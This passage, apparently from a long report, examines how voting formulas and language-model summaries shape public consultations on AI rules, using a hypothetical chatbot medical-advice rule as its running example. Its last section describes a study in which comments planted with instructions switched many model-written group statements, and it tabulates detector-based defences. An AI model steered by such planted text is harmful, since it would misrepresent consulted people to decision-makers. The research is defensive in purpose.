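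Polis next gives each statement a score for group-aware consensus. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a page from the non-profit behind Polis, explains the score as a defence against the "tyranny of the majority". For each group, the software estimates the chance that a random member would agree with the statement, and then it multiplies the estimates together:

score = (agreements + 1)/(votes + 2) for group 1 × (agreements + 1)/(votes + 2) for group 2 × …

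The extra 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half for a group that has not voted yet and prevent division by zero. They hardly matter once there are many votes.

Suppose 1,000 of the chatbot's users form groups of 800 and 200, and everyone votes on two statements. Statement A is "The chatbot should give a plain answer and nothing else". Statement B is "The chatbot should give a plain answer and then say where to find care".

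| Statement | Agree, group of 800 | Agree, group of 200 | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 720 (90%) | 40 (20%) | 76% | 0.18 |
| B | 520 (65%) | 140 (70%) | 66% | 0.45 |

The scores come from these sums:

A: 721/802 × 41/202 = 0.899 × 0.203 ≈ 0.18

B: 521/802 × 141/202 = 0.650 × 0.698 ≈ 0.45

A majority vote would choose A by ten points, while Polis ranks B far higher because A has so little support in the smaller group. The 200 people in that group nearly have a veto. The score is designed to do this, and it makes sense for a company that wants a rule few users will strongly resent.

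The score can also favour a small group more than its users might expect. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one group of 70 people and another of 30, in which 60 people in total approve of a statement. If 42 of them come from the larger group and 18 from the smaller, approval is 60% in both, and the score (without the extra 1 and 2) is 0.36. If 30 come from each group, the score rises to 0.43, even though most of the larger group does not approve. Remesh, a similar platform, avoids this by using the lowest approval rate in any group as the score.

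### How much depends on the grouping

Blair and colleagues' more basic objection is that Polis divides people into groups only once, and everything then depends on that division. They tested the score on approval votes researchers collected during French presidential elections. In the 2007 data, 47% of voters approved of the centrist François Bayrou, and those voters held varied opinions about the other candidates. He was an obvious bridging candidate, but Polis's score ranked him 11th out of 12. The candidate it ranked first had fewer supporters, and they were more alike.

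Missing votes make the problem worse. Blair and colleagues hid some of the French votes and checked how well each method could recover the ranking it produced from all the votes. Polis's ranking became noticeably less reliable when fewer than half of the votes were visible. When they also imitated the way Polis chooses which statements to show people, its ranking tended to run opposite to the correct one if few votes were available. In a public collection of real Polis conversations, the median conversation has 15.5% of the possible votes.

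The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that scores can vary significantly with the choice of groups. Blair and colleagues propose scores that don't rely on fixed groups. One of these, pairwise disagreement, counts every pair of people who approve of a statement and gives more weight to pairs who disagree about most other statements. In their tests, it was much more stable when votes were missing.

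They also applied three scores to a real Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage, and each picked a different winner:

- Polis's score chose a worry that customers would pay more and then go out less (59% approval).
- Pairwise disagreement chose a comment calling the policy a good but imperfect start on income inequality (72%).
- Another of their scores, based on the lowest approval rate on either side of each division, chose a comment that no business should pay less than a livable wage (63%).

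Depending on which formula the software used, a city council that read only the top-ranked statement would have learned either that the public was worried about prices or that it supported the policy. All three formulas are reasonable attempts to measure common ground. Although the voters judged the statements, whoever chose the formula decided which of their judgements the council would notice first.

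### Several statements instead of one

On some questions, any single statement would misrepresent many people. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) therefore produce a slate, a short list of statements that together represent the participants. A language model predicts how well a given statement would capture a given person's view, and it writes new statements to suit a particular set of people.

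With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The software uses the model to generate the statement that would best satisfy 20 people, measured by how satisfied the least satisfied person would be. It assigns those people to the statement and repeats the process with the remaining 80 until everyone has a statement.

Fish and colleagues prove that this gives what they call balanced justified representation. With n people and k statements, the software assigns about n/k people to each statement. The guarantee is that no group of n/k or more people would all rate some other possible statement at or above a certain level while every one of them rates their assigned statement below that level. This covers every statement anyone could write, including those no participant thought of.

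If the chatbot company has 10,000 comments and chooses five statements, a group needs 2,000 people to have a claim to one, so the 1,400 people who wanted a plain answer without advice to see a doctor would fall short. With eight statements, the threshold drops to 1,250 and they would qualify, provided that one statement could suit them all. The organiser who picks five or eight might not realise that this choice affects whether the result reflects the views of people without a doctor.

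The guarantee is also limited. It is met once a single member of a neglected group has a good enough statement, even if the others are still badly represented. It does not protect a lone expert such as the hospital pharmacist, because she is a group of one. The proof also assumes that the model predicts opinions perfectly and writes the best possible statement. Fish and colleagues acknowledge this and test the model's performance separately. They expect the method to become more reliable as language models improve.

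Their pilot was on abortion policy, a hard subject for any method that looks for consensus. They collected written opinions from 100 US residents, condensed them into five statements, and then surveyed 100 other residents. They matched these people to the statements in equal-sized groups, and 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Only one felt less than "well" represented.

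This is a strong result for five statements on such a divisive subject, and using new people to judge the slate shows that it did not merely repeat its contributors' words. But the new people could not amend it, so their ratings are evidence that it described views accurately, not that they consented to it. The chatbot company could use a slate to learn that its users hold five different views, but it would still have to take the hardest step and choose one rule.

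A sequel, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), turns the method into a more practical system called PROSE, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its only inputs are some text about each person and the desired length of the slate. The model found writing good statements considerably harder than predicting opinions, so PROSE generates many candidates and keeps the one with the most supporters.

### What an endorsement proves

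Suppose the company puts the statement "Everyone deserves accurate medical information" to its 1,000 users. If 98% of each group agree, the statement's Polis score is about 0.95, more than double that of statement B. But the statement is compatible with the permissive rule, the cautious rule and almost any rule in between. The company could adopt whichever rule it already preferred and truthfully report that nearly all its users had endorsed the principle behind it.

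Tessler and colleagues, who design these systems, warn in their 2026 paper that maximising endorsement in large groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They found the statements from small groups informative, and the outside judges agreed, but they do not assume that the same would be true with 1,000 people. They propose building up from small groups. A thousand residents would split into 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every level.

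This would make a large exercise much easier to check, but it may not prevent blandness, since each level keeps mainly what its statements have in common. If one table insists on mentioning free clinics and the other 99 never think of it, the idea could be dropped in either of the two remaining rounds of compromise.

Blair and colleagues point out that their scores don't account for what statements mean, and suggest that a person or a language model could give platitudes less weight. That would help, although somebody would have to decide what counts as a platitude. Fish and colleagues address the problem in their design by requiring each statement to express a whole viewpoint, because slates of statements about separate aspects would tend to be "vague" and "inoffensive".

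A related suspicion is that the Habermas Machine raised agreement only by leaving out differences. The experiments partly answer this, because participants rated a position fixed in advance rather than the machine's own text, so bland wording could not have raised measured agreement directly. Some people changed sides. But the measure records only which side a person takes, so someone who agrees "as long as it mentions free clinics" counts the same as someone who agrees without conditions. The researchers also took the second measurement immediately after the discussion, and in 60% of rounds participants said their view had not changed.

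Tessler and colleagues also reply that common ground, as they use the term, consists of claims that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply. A statement can report that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and people may endorse it as a fair account of where the discussion ended. That is a sensible goal, but the experiments asked participants "do you personally agree with this statement?", not whether it was a fair account. The user without a doctor could agree with every sentence of a statement that never mentions her problem.

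The chatbot company should therefore ask people whether its draft includes what matters most to them, which would test fidelity, and whether they could accept it as the rule, which would test consent. It should also let them reject every draft. A ranking produces a winner even when everyone dislikes all the drafts, so coming first is weak evidence of acceptance.

Some critics object to making agreement the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's (2025) argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas himself never said deliberation should be organised to reach consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández (2025), who argues that a system's target, training data and method of aggregation contain assumptions about what deliberation is for.

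Tessler and colleagues answer that the machine's statements are only proposals, which people can criticise and ultimately reject. This is a good reply to anyone who fears that the machine will make the decision, but it does not fully answer Palomo Hernández, because the five users never had a say in whether the system should look for agreement or in the voting rule it uses. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, raise a similar concern about the ten teams that OpenAI funded in 2023 to design ways for the public to contribute to AI. They found that the projects shared several mostly unspoken assumptions, and they encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

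Machine drafting also reduces contact between people. An article on Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* page argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues concede that private mediation does little to build trust or empathy between participants. This may not matter much for a medical rule for a chatbot, since the chatbot's users will never have to work together. It would matter more to neighbours who have to carry out a plan they agreed on.

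Nothing depended on the outcome of DeepMind's experiments either. Tessler and colleagues ask whether people would still take part in good faith if real political decisions were at stake, and note that some might learn to misstate their views to manipulate the result. People may also endorse a statement about prisons in an online study more readily than they would endorse a law.

Endorsement still has value because someone who has read a draft, seen it revised in response to an objection and then accepted it has a better reason to think the result was rightly made than someone who only sent a comment. But only the people who judged the draft have this reason. Lafont's objection applies to everyone else, who can at most treat the endorsement as a recommendation.

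### Who has time to judge

The company could avoid Lafont's objection by asking everyone affected to judge the draft, but judging takes time. A round on one question with the Habermas Machine lasted about 15 minutes. At that rate, the 10,000 commenters would spend a total of 2,500 hours on the medical rule alone, and the busiest people would be the most likely to skip it.

*Habermolt* (2026) argues that human attention is now the main limit on these systems. A model can combine thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper proposes delegating deliberation to AI representatives. This would save people a lot of time, but it would also remove the human judgement that was supposed to make a machine-written draft legitimate. If one model writes the statement and other models approve it, the person it represents hasn't approved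 it themselves, as a client does by signing a letter their lawyer drafted.

The Habermas Machine suggests a better way to divide the work between predicted and real votes. Predicted votes can narrow 16 drafts to a few, so that people don't have to read the rest, and people can then decide by vote whether any of the few is acceptable. The company could also ask a random sample to judge the draft in detail and give everyone else a short period to object.

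Even then, some people may refuse to take part because a machine is involved. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. A company asking how its chatbot should behave especially needs to hear from those sceptics. If they stay away, the draft could win approval in every opinion group that Polis finds, because the sceptics would not be in any of them.

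## The case against putting language models between the public and a decision

There are principled reasons to object to using a language model in a public consultation, although some people who stay away because of it may simply dislike AI. Some philosophers worry about what is lost when a model speaks for citizens. Some computer scientists object that nobody can follow the process. Other critics doubt that public preferences should set an AI's values at all, however well anyone summarises them.

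### What a model's account cannot replace

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (2024), the philosophers Lazar and Manuali reviewed projects that use language models in democratic deliberation, including the Habermas Machine and generative social choice. They judged them against six purposes of democracy: treating citizens as equals, authorising those in power and holding them to account, giving people a part in political life, reconciling opponents, letting people change one another's minds, and pooling knowledge.

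They conclude that models should stay out of formal decisions by public institutions but could improve the informal debate around them. Their main argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Democracy has to let people with conflicting interests and values live together, so the losers need a reason to accept the result.
2. They have that reason only if the procedure is fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge.
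3. Language models do not meet these standards, and arguably never will.
4. Language models should therefore not settle formal democratic decisions or replace the procedures that do.

The 2,500 commenters who wanted the chatbot to say only "see a doctor" could ask for a recount if they lost a vote. But if a model's summary reads "on balance, contributors favour plain answers", they cannot see how the model weighed the comments or whether a second run would have produced the same conclusion. Someone might even have hidden an instruction to the model in a comment, a trick known as prompt injection.

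Lazar and Manuali are less strict about summaries than about decisions. They think accurate summaries would serve all six purposes, and that models could eventually help governments learn much more from consultations. But nearly every summary helps one side, and if its accuracy is easy to question, the other side can use that as an excuse to ignore it. They cite a 2023 attempt to analyse comments on AI policy sent to a US agency, in which the models often changed the meaning in subtle but significant ways.

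Even an accurate summary would lose some of what people's own words provide, including the chance to be changed by another person. A user who wants the chatbot only to say "see a doctor" might reconsider after hearing from a woman who has no doctor, and would know why. Reading that 14% of contributors did not want the advice is unlikely to have that effect. Lazar and Manuali value this kind of exchange for its own sake, as well as for the better decisions it can produce.

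People also cannot develop civic virtue by leaving political participation to software. Predictions based on existing opinions may miss the unusual person who proposes a new idea. Critics cited in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* add that treating democracy's problems as technical ones depoliticises them and bypasses the organisations that normally mediate between citizens and the state.

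The last loss is accountability. A manager can ask an official why she left out the pharmacist's letter and discipline her for it. Officials also have different biases, which partly cancel out, while a single model can repeat the same bias in every consultation that uses it. Lazar and Manuali therefore hold a machine to a higher standard than a person doing the same job.

### Where the formal process begins

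Outside formal decisions, Lazar and Manuali would let models translate and simplify official documents, help moderate online discussions and re-rank social media feeds. Enríquez and colleagues are much more hopeful about AI in democracy, but they also want to keep models away from formal decisions. Yet they would let models summarise thousands of contributions, and a summary of a government consultation feeds directly into a formal decision. Lazar and Manuali admit that the formal and informal spheres are not sharply separated.

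It is also unclear how far their argument applies to an AI company. They say that equality and authorisation matter much more when the state uses force than when people discuss how chatbots should talk, and they see little harm in using models to help the public design chatbots. This seems right for a chatbot's tone but less convincing for the medical rule, which affects what millions of people learn about their own treatment. Lazar's other work supports this doubt. According to Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), Lazar argues that algorithms already exercise power by shaping what people may know and what options they have, and that whoever deploys them owes the public an explanation.

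### Human summaries lose things too

The best reply to Lazar and Manuali is that the usual alternative to a machine summary is a human one, which may be no better. Officials at South Africa's Treasury kept most of the comments on the procurement bill from reaching lawmakers, and they did so without software. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examines how Australia, Colombia and the United States invited comments on the risks of AI. None of the three made a special effort to hear from a diverse public, and officials did not appear responsive to the few people who took part.

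This reply weakens the point about accountability. An official who signs a machine's summary can answer for its omissions, as she would for a junior colleague's. But signing it does not stop the tool from missing the same things in every department that uses it. To prevent that, departments would have to use different models or have people read a random sample of the comments each time.

Software can also carry people's own words to others instead of replacing them. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI and Collective Decisions* with 181 paid online participants. An AI interviewer had spoken with people for about 45 minutes each about their lives and their views on workplace policies, such as the minimum wage. A model then predicted each person's support for a proposal and placed everyone on a chart. Participants who used the chart could click on a person to hear recorded excerpts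 of that person's experiences, and the software steered them to three people with different positions. They then saw the result of a majority vote.

Everyone in the experiment faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Even so, those who had used the chart saw the decisions as more legitimate and trusted the process more. But they weren't consistently more willing to engage with people who disagreed with them, and hearing opposing views sometimes made the divisions more obvious.

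The experiment supports Lazar and Manuali's view that people on the losing side of a decision need more than the result, and it suggests that AI can help provide what else they need. But it measured only descriptive legitimacy, which is whether people regard a decision as legitimate, and a model chose the excerpts they heard. A slanted selection might therefore have reassured them just as well.

### A process nobody can follow

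Grossi raises an objection that would hold even if every summary were accurate. Grossi argues that democratic decisions should be transparent, meaning that people can easily replicate the steps from input to outcome. Nobody can do this with a large language model, because each output depends on an enormous number of hidden parameters. If people cannot replicate a computation, it cannot be justified to them. High-stakes processes should therefore perhaps use a transparent algorithm, even if it performs worse. Grossi makes an exception for frequent, low-stakes decisions and thinks models could be extremely useful for translation.

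Making the summaries accurate does not resolve this objection, because the people affected cannot tell an accurate summary from a slanted one. Abiri makes a similar point about public acceptance, arguing that even a correct result looks arbitrary to people who can't tell why a system acted.

A transparent alternative is to select comments that people wrote instead of generating new text. Suppose 100 users vote on three comments, and the company's report has room for two:

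- A: "Give me a plain answer."
- B: "Tell me when to see a doctor."
- C: "I have no doctor to see."

Seventy users approve of only comments A and B, and the other 30 approve of only comment C. The coverage rule counts the users who approve of at least one selected comment. The harmonic scoring rule gives each user 1 point for the first selected comment they approve of, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third, and so on.

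| Selection | Coverage | Harmonic score |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 70 | 70 × 1.5 = 105 |
| A and C | 70 + 30 = 100 | 70 + 30 = 100 |

Coverage selects A and C, while harmonic scoring selects A and B and drops the 30 people without a doctor. Anyone can check this with a calculator, and those 30 people can see which rule excluded them and argue for the other one. They could not do that if a language model had left them out of a paragraph.

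Transparent methods have their own problems. Grossi points out that when Polis fills in missing votes, it attributes opinions to people who never expressed them. These methods also can't combine half-formed points from many comments into one clear argument, as a good summary can.

### Whether people are any easier to inspect

Grossi's test is very strict, since no one can replicate how an official read 2,200 lines of comments either. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) discusses the worry that critics hold AI to a higher standard than people. It replies that the same standard should apply to both, because an opaque procedure can threaten the autonomy of those it affects whether a machine or a person carries it out. Many human summaries would also fail that standard.

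But institutions have had a long time to learn how to manage human judgement. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) cites written criteria, training about bias, and panels that share important decisions as examples. Equivalent safeguards for machine summaries are newer, though some are easy to provide. Abiri distinguishes between opacity caused by a model's complexity and opacity a company creates by keeping its data and prompts secret. The chatbot company could end much of the secrecy by publishing the instructions it gave the model. Where nobody can explain each output, Abiri would accept substitutes, including published principles for the system, short letters giving reasons for important decisions, and a reliable way to have a decision reviewed.

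*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that people exaggerate how much technical complexity prevents useful disclosure. Decision-makers choose how opaque their tools are, often accepting more opacity for only a small gain in performance, and opacity may help them avoid accountability. A company that says "nobody knows why the model wrote that" should therefore explain why it chose that model.

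Tessler and colleagues concede that opacity can undermine the legitimacy of what their Habermas Machine writes. They reply that people can see how its voting rule weighs different views and can change the rule. This is an advantage over asking a chatbot for a compromise. But a model predicts most of the votes, so knowing the rule doesn't let a participant on the losing side check the votes unless the system shows her the predictions.

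### Links back to the original comments

If a summary links to its sources, readers can inspect it without understanding the model. For *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government*, Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues (2026) built a tool that provides these links for city council meetings in Ann Arbor and Seattle. It summarises ten public comments on each topic, and clicking a citation opens the transcript and the video of the person speaking.

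Yan and colleagues surveyed 72 residents before and after they used the tool. The share who felt that local government heard their voice rose from 28% to 46%, and the share who knew their city's rules for public comment rose from 53% to 74%. But the share who believed that commenters can influence the council barely changed, from 49% to 51%. The researchers had expected this, because the tool does not show how the council voted or why.

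More residents felt heard, even though they had said nothing to the council and it had done nothing for them. The study had no comparison group, so some of the increase may have come from answering the same questions twice. If the increase is real, it should worry anyone who relies on surveys to show that a consultation was legitimate.

The links answer part of the objection that the model is opaque. A reader can follow them to catch an invented claim or a distorted quotation without knowing anything about the model. Omissions are harder to find, because the software picks ten comments from 647 in Ann Arbor or 1,292 in Seattle, and the links lead only to comments the summary used. To make omissions visible, the chatbot company would also have to publish the comments it left out and let contributors look up what happened to theirs.

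### Fair input can still produce bad values

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, have a more basic objection, which would apply even if people read every comment perfectly:

1. A fair process for collecting views does not make those views true or good.
2. Many widely held views are false or harmful.
3. An AI system that adopts such views gives them a fluent, authoritative voice and helps to entrench them.
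4. Aggregated preferences should therefore not set an AI's basic values.

They cite a UNICEF estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think a child needs physical punishment to be raised properly. In Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half of respondents to one survey said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. Some of their other evidence is weaker. For example, they report that 68% of Europeans think bribes and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, but people can believe that and still hate it.

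Kazeev and Phan propose a fixed "floor" in place of aggregated preferences. An AI system should aim to solve the user's problem competently while being factually accurate, honest and lawful. Public preferences could still settle matters of style and genuine trade-offs between values, as long as the result respects the floor. If 90% of commenters wanted a chatbot to tell everyone that the maximum dose on the packet was safe, it should still not say so to a patient with kidney disease. But the public could reasonably decide whether a safe answer should end with advice to see a doctor.

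This division makes sense for the medical rule, and the distinction between a fair process and a good result is correct. But much of the argument concerns what people reward in the moment, which differs from what they say they want when asked. Kazeev and Phan themselves note that people say they want accurate and honest AI, then give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. That is a good reason not to train a model on quick ratings, but a much weaker reason to ignore a careful consultation, which might well produce the same floor.

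The floor may also be too weak to exclude the views that worry them most. Physical punishment of children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, so requiring advice to be lawful does not rule out advice in favour of it. Competence counts against that advice only if someone has already decided that the child's health matters more than obedience. Someone therefore has to choose further moral principles to add to the floor.

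### Who may choose the principles

Principles chosen without the public need their own justification. Kazeev and Phan reply that each principle in the floor can be checked against a standard other than public opinion. For example, a statement is accurate if it matches reality, and the competence of advice can be judged by its results. They concede that relying on such standards is itself a choice rooted in a particular tradition, and they want developers to publish the floor and let affected communities challenge it.

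This reply is strong for factual accuracy, since a company does not need a vote to justify telling the truth about kidney disease. It is much weaker where the standard leaves room for judgement, such as on how much an assistant may exaggerate in a sales pitch. Kazeev and Phan call the strictness of enforcement a pragmatic compromise, and at present the developer makes that compromise.

Abiri argues that careful procedures and well-written rules cannot give a company the authority to govern, because that authority has to come from an identifiable political community. Abiri would bring developers' rules under binding public law and give affected people ways to contest and shape them. Democratic states also limit what majorities can do, and Lazar and Manuali want constitutional protection for basic rights and persistent minorities. But citizens can usually trace a constitution's authority to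 a public act, such as a vote or a convention. Limits written by a developer, however wise, have no such origin.

### What better models would change

Better models would resolve the complaint that summaries distort or invent what people said. Lazar and Manuali did their main survey of the research in mid-2024, and today's models are far more capable. Models can also help people check summaries. Tessler and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which criticisms written by a model helped people find more flaws in summaries.

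The objection that models are opaque could get harder to answer as they improve. A stronger model can condense more comments than any person could read, so people have to trust more of the result without checking it. Tools that explain a model's internal workings might help, but greater accuracy alone would not help the losing side understand why it lost.

Better summarising cannot give people the experience of changing their minds together or make a model answerable for its mistakes. Even a model that could flag a popular but dangerous belief about doses could not give the company the right to decide how much risk its users should be free to take.

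## Whether a machine summary keeps what people said

Supporters and critics of machine summaries both expect them to improve as language models do. This is hard to check, because a summary of 10,000 comments can go wrong in several ways, and the usual scores detect only some of them.

### What a test should measure

For the chatbot company's two-page summary, fidelity involves at least five things:

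- coverage: whether each distinct view appears at all
- accuracy: whether people really said what the summary attributes to them
- proportion: whether a reader gets the right idea of how many people hold each view
- neutrality: whether the wording favours a side
- survival of rare but important points, such as the pharmacist's warning about kidney disease.

Some of these conflict. If a 1,000-word summary gave every comment equal space, the pharmacist's comment would get a tenth of a word. A guarantee of proportional representation, like the one in generative social choice, would not help her either.

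Common metrics can also score inaccurate summaries above accurate ones. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) invented a debate in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste of money, and Ringo prefers pastries. They scored four summaries with BERTScore, a standard measure of how closely two texts match in meaning. A faithful summary scored 0.79, but an accurate paraphrase scored only 0.62, lower than a summary that swapped John's and Paul's opinions (0.72) and one that left Ringo out (0.71).

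Cunningham and colleagues therefore score each speaker separately. A second model reads only the summary and reconstructs what each person said, and software compares the reconstruction with the original speech. The swapped summary's score then falls to 0.50, below the paraphrase's 0.56. The method can also distinguish a summary that leaves people out from one that misrepresents them.

### What DeliberationBank found

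Another approach is to ask people whether a summary represents them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) did this with 7,500 people in the United States and called the dataset DeliberationBank. The researchers wrote five questions with two sides, such as whether to accept more refugees, and five open questions, such as how to change tipping. For each question, 300 people wrote an opinion, for a total of 3,000.

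Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, then wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. The researchers recruited another 4,500 people, six for each summary. Each wrote an opinion on the question and rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that opinion, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it. Each person also compared that summary with a second one.

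The researchers used these 4,500 evaluations to build an automatic judge, a small language model that takes a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts the ratings that person would give. They trained it on 3,600 evaluations and tested it on the other 900. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model.

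A correlation of 0.48 is strong enough to compare averages over thousands of opinions, but too weak to show whether a summary kept any one comment. The models also had not summarised the raters' own opinions, so the judge learned to predict whether a summary happens to match someone's view, which is slightly different from whether it kept what that person wrote.

The researchers used the judge to compare 18 models on summaries of 10 to 300 opinions. Average scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.62 out of 1, or roughly 3.4 to 4.0 on the five-point scale, so the choice of model made a modest difference. Scores rose with the number of opinions up to about 100, then levelled off. The researchers take this as a sign that models make poor use of larger collections. It also means the average person fared no worse in a summary of 300 opinions than in a summary of 100.

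The summaries were less representative of people who thought they held minority views. The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two of the questions and asked the writers whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. Those who said yes got lower scores for representation, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed their lives, or about 0.6 and 0.2 points on the five-point scale.

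Many people misjudge how unusual they are, so the researchers also had software pick out opinions unlike the rest. One person welcomed tariffs for restarting conversations about race, and another used AI to help ferment kombucha. Across all ten questions, these unusual opinions scored about 0.036 lower than the others, while opinions chosen at random scored only 0.001 lower. The gap was similar for all 18 models, so switching models would not have fixed it.

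Some gap is unavoidable, because a short text can't repeat everything. But the average does not show how serious the losses are. It would be 0.036 whether every unusual opinion lost a little detail or one in ten lost 0.36 and the rest lost nothing. The second case would be much worse for someone like the pharmacist. Enríquez and colleagues also point out that minority perspectives are often scarce in the text that models learn from.

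### Whether the order of comments matters

The introduction to *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* names order bias among the problems the study identified, but the study's own experiment found no consistent link between an opinion's place in the input and how well the summary represented it. The researchers tested two models, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B, on lists of 500 and 1,000 opinions.

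Other work has found that input order affects summaries. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) warns that a summary can read fluently while giving too much weight to whatever came first. Cunningham and colleagues tested five models on 50 European Parliament debates. The two Claude models covered early speakers best, and two small models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, omitted many speakers in the middle. GPT-5's coverage was nearly even.

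The two studies' results may differ because they measured different things. In DeliberationBank, an opinion in the middle of the list counts as represented if someone near the start said the same thing. In the parliamentary study, the summary had to convey what each particular speaker had said. If this explanation is right, the order of the input does little harm to common views and much more to a point that only one person makes.

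Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on order bias. Cunningham and colleagues had more success with a stepwise method, in which the model summarises each speech separately under fixed headings (issue, position, arguments, proposals), combines the summaries under each heading, and then writes the final text. This evened out the coverage considerably, although for GPT-5 and the Claude models it did so partly by giving the earliest speakers less coverage.

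The stepwise method did not remove two other biases. The Claude models' summaries included more of what left-of-centre parties had said. They also represented speeches in languages other than English less faithfully, even when the models worked from the Parliament's own English translations, which may already have lost some of the meaning.

Even a fluent translation can lose a concept. *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (Zaghouani, 2026) gives the example of *demokaraasi*, which Wolof speakers in Senegal associate more with collective security and solidarity than with choosing between candidates. A summary that translated it as "democracy" would mislead most English readers.

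### Newer models

In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1,260 real comments on a US proposal about which foods shops must stock if they accept food benefits. The models told support from opposition with 91–96% accuracy. But when asked to label each comment's main argument in their own words, all four agreed on only 1.4% of the comments, even after software had merged labels with similar meanings.

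A convenience store worker wrote that a minimum stock of each product would leave perishable food to spoil. GPT-5.4 labelled the comment a burden on small stores, Gemini labelled it inventory waste, and the other two models labelled it an impact on small business. All of these labels are reasonable, but an official who saw only a count of "small business" comments might never learn about the wasted food.

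Agreement rose to 29.9% when the models had to choose from 17 themes written by experts. Najera and colleagues argue that the list suppressed the disagreement without resolving it, because the models no longer had labels for other readings. The models' choices matched the researchers' on 41–70% of a test set. A company that reports only how well its tool separates support from opposition is therefore reporting performance on only the easiest part of the task.

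Models can also make people seem to agree more than they do. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues studied this in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), using film reviews, which often contradict one another. GPT-5 and one smaller model handled the contradictions reasonably well, but others did much worse. Results were more consistent when software first combined the reviewers' verdicts on features such as plot and pacing, and the model only put the result into words.

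The chatbot company could similarly have software count positions before a model writes anything. A table of positions would still leave out people's reasons, such as not having a doctor.

Some of the older failures are now less severe. The better models reliably identify which side a commenter is on, and GPT-5 shows little order bias. But these models still organise the same comments in very different ways. The DeliberationBank tests on minority views used models from 2025, so newer models may do better on them.

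### Comparisons with people

In 2024, Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC, had people and a model summarise the same documents. According to Riotact (2024), the model was Meta's Llama2-70B, and the reviewers who marked the summaries did not know AI had written any of them. TechBriefly reports that ten staff members and the model each summarised five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry, and the staff scored 81% and the model 47%.

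The reviewers said that the model's summaries often missed emphasis, nuance and context, and might create extra work because someone would have to check them against the originals. Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* notes that three of the five reviewers guessed they were reading AI text, which could have affected their marks. The trial was very small and the model is several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

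More recent evidence weakens the case for treating human judgment as the gold standard. In the British pilots, officials agreed with each other about as often as they agreed with the machine. Najera and colleagues had one person label 40 of the food comments, then showed that person the models' labels. The annotator changed 21 labels, a higher share than any model changed after seeing the others' answers. Nine of the 21 new labels were ones that neither the annotator nor any model had given in the first round. This suggests that people and models notice different things, although one annotator is slim evidence.

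Using another model to judge human and machine summaries would cost little, but AI judges are unreliable. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four AI judges and found that swapping the order of two summaries reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that AI judges prefer machine-written summaries to human ones, even when a different model wrote them. A fair trial would have officials and a current model summarize the same comments, then ask the commenters which summary represented them better without telling them who wrote each one.

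### Text planted to steer the summary

So far, the comments have been sincere. But a comment can contain a planted instruction, and a language model may follow it because it processes comments and instructions as the same kind of text.

In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) used opinions from the Habermas Machine experiments to measure how often this works. He replaced one opinion in each small group with planted text, had seven small models write the group's statement, and checked whether the statement still took the same position.

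Groups without a clear majority were the most vulnerable. When the planted text pushed for agreement, 79.2% of statements that had been ambiguous switched to agreeing, as did 58% of those that had disagreed. Text that pushed for disagreement switched 49.2% of ambiguous statements and 35.3% of agreeing ones. Some of these switches may have happened only because the planted text replaced a real opinion, and losing one opinion can tip an evenly split group.

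Gudiño-Rosero then added three defences to one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, one on top of another.

| Defences in place | Statements that changed position |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A detector that removes suspicious text | 47.7% |
| The detector, with each opinion reduced to a position and a list of reasons | 41.6% |
| Both of these, with the model trained to count positions before it writes | 20.2% |

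The detector caught more than 99% of the planted texts and flagged no genuine opinions, yet the rate fell by only about ten points. Most of the remaining errors therefore can't come from the model following planted texts, since nearly all of them had been removed. The biggest improvement came from training the model to count, which suggests that this small model had trouble working out what the majority thought even without interference. However, the full set of defences changed the position of about 15% of statements when nobody had planted anything.

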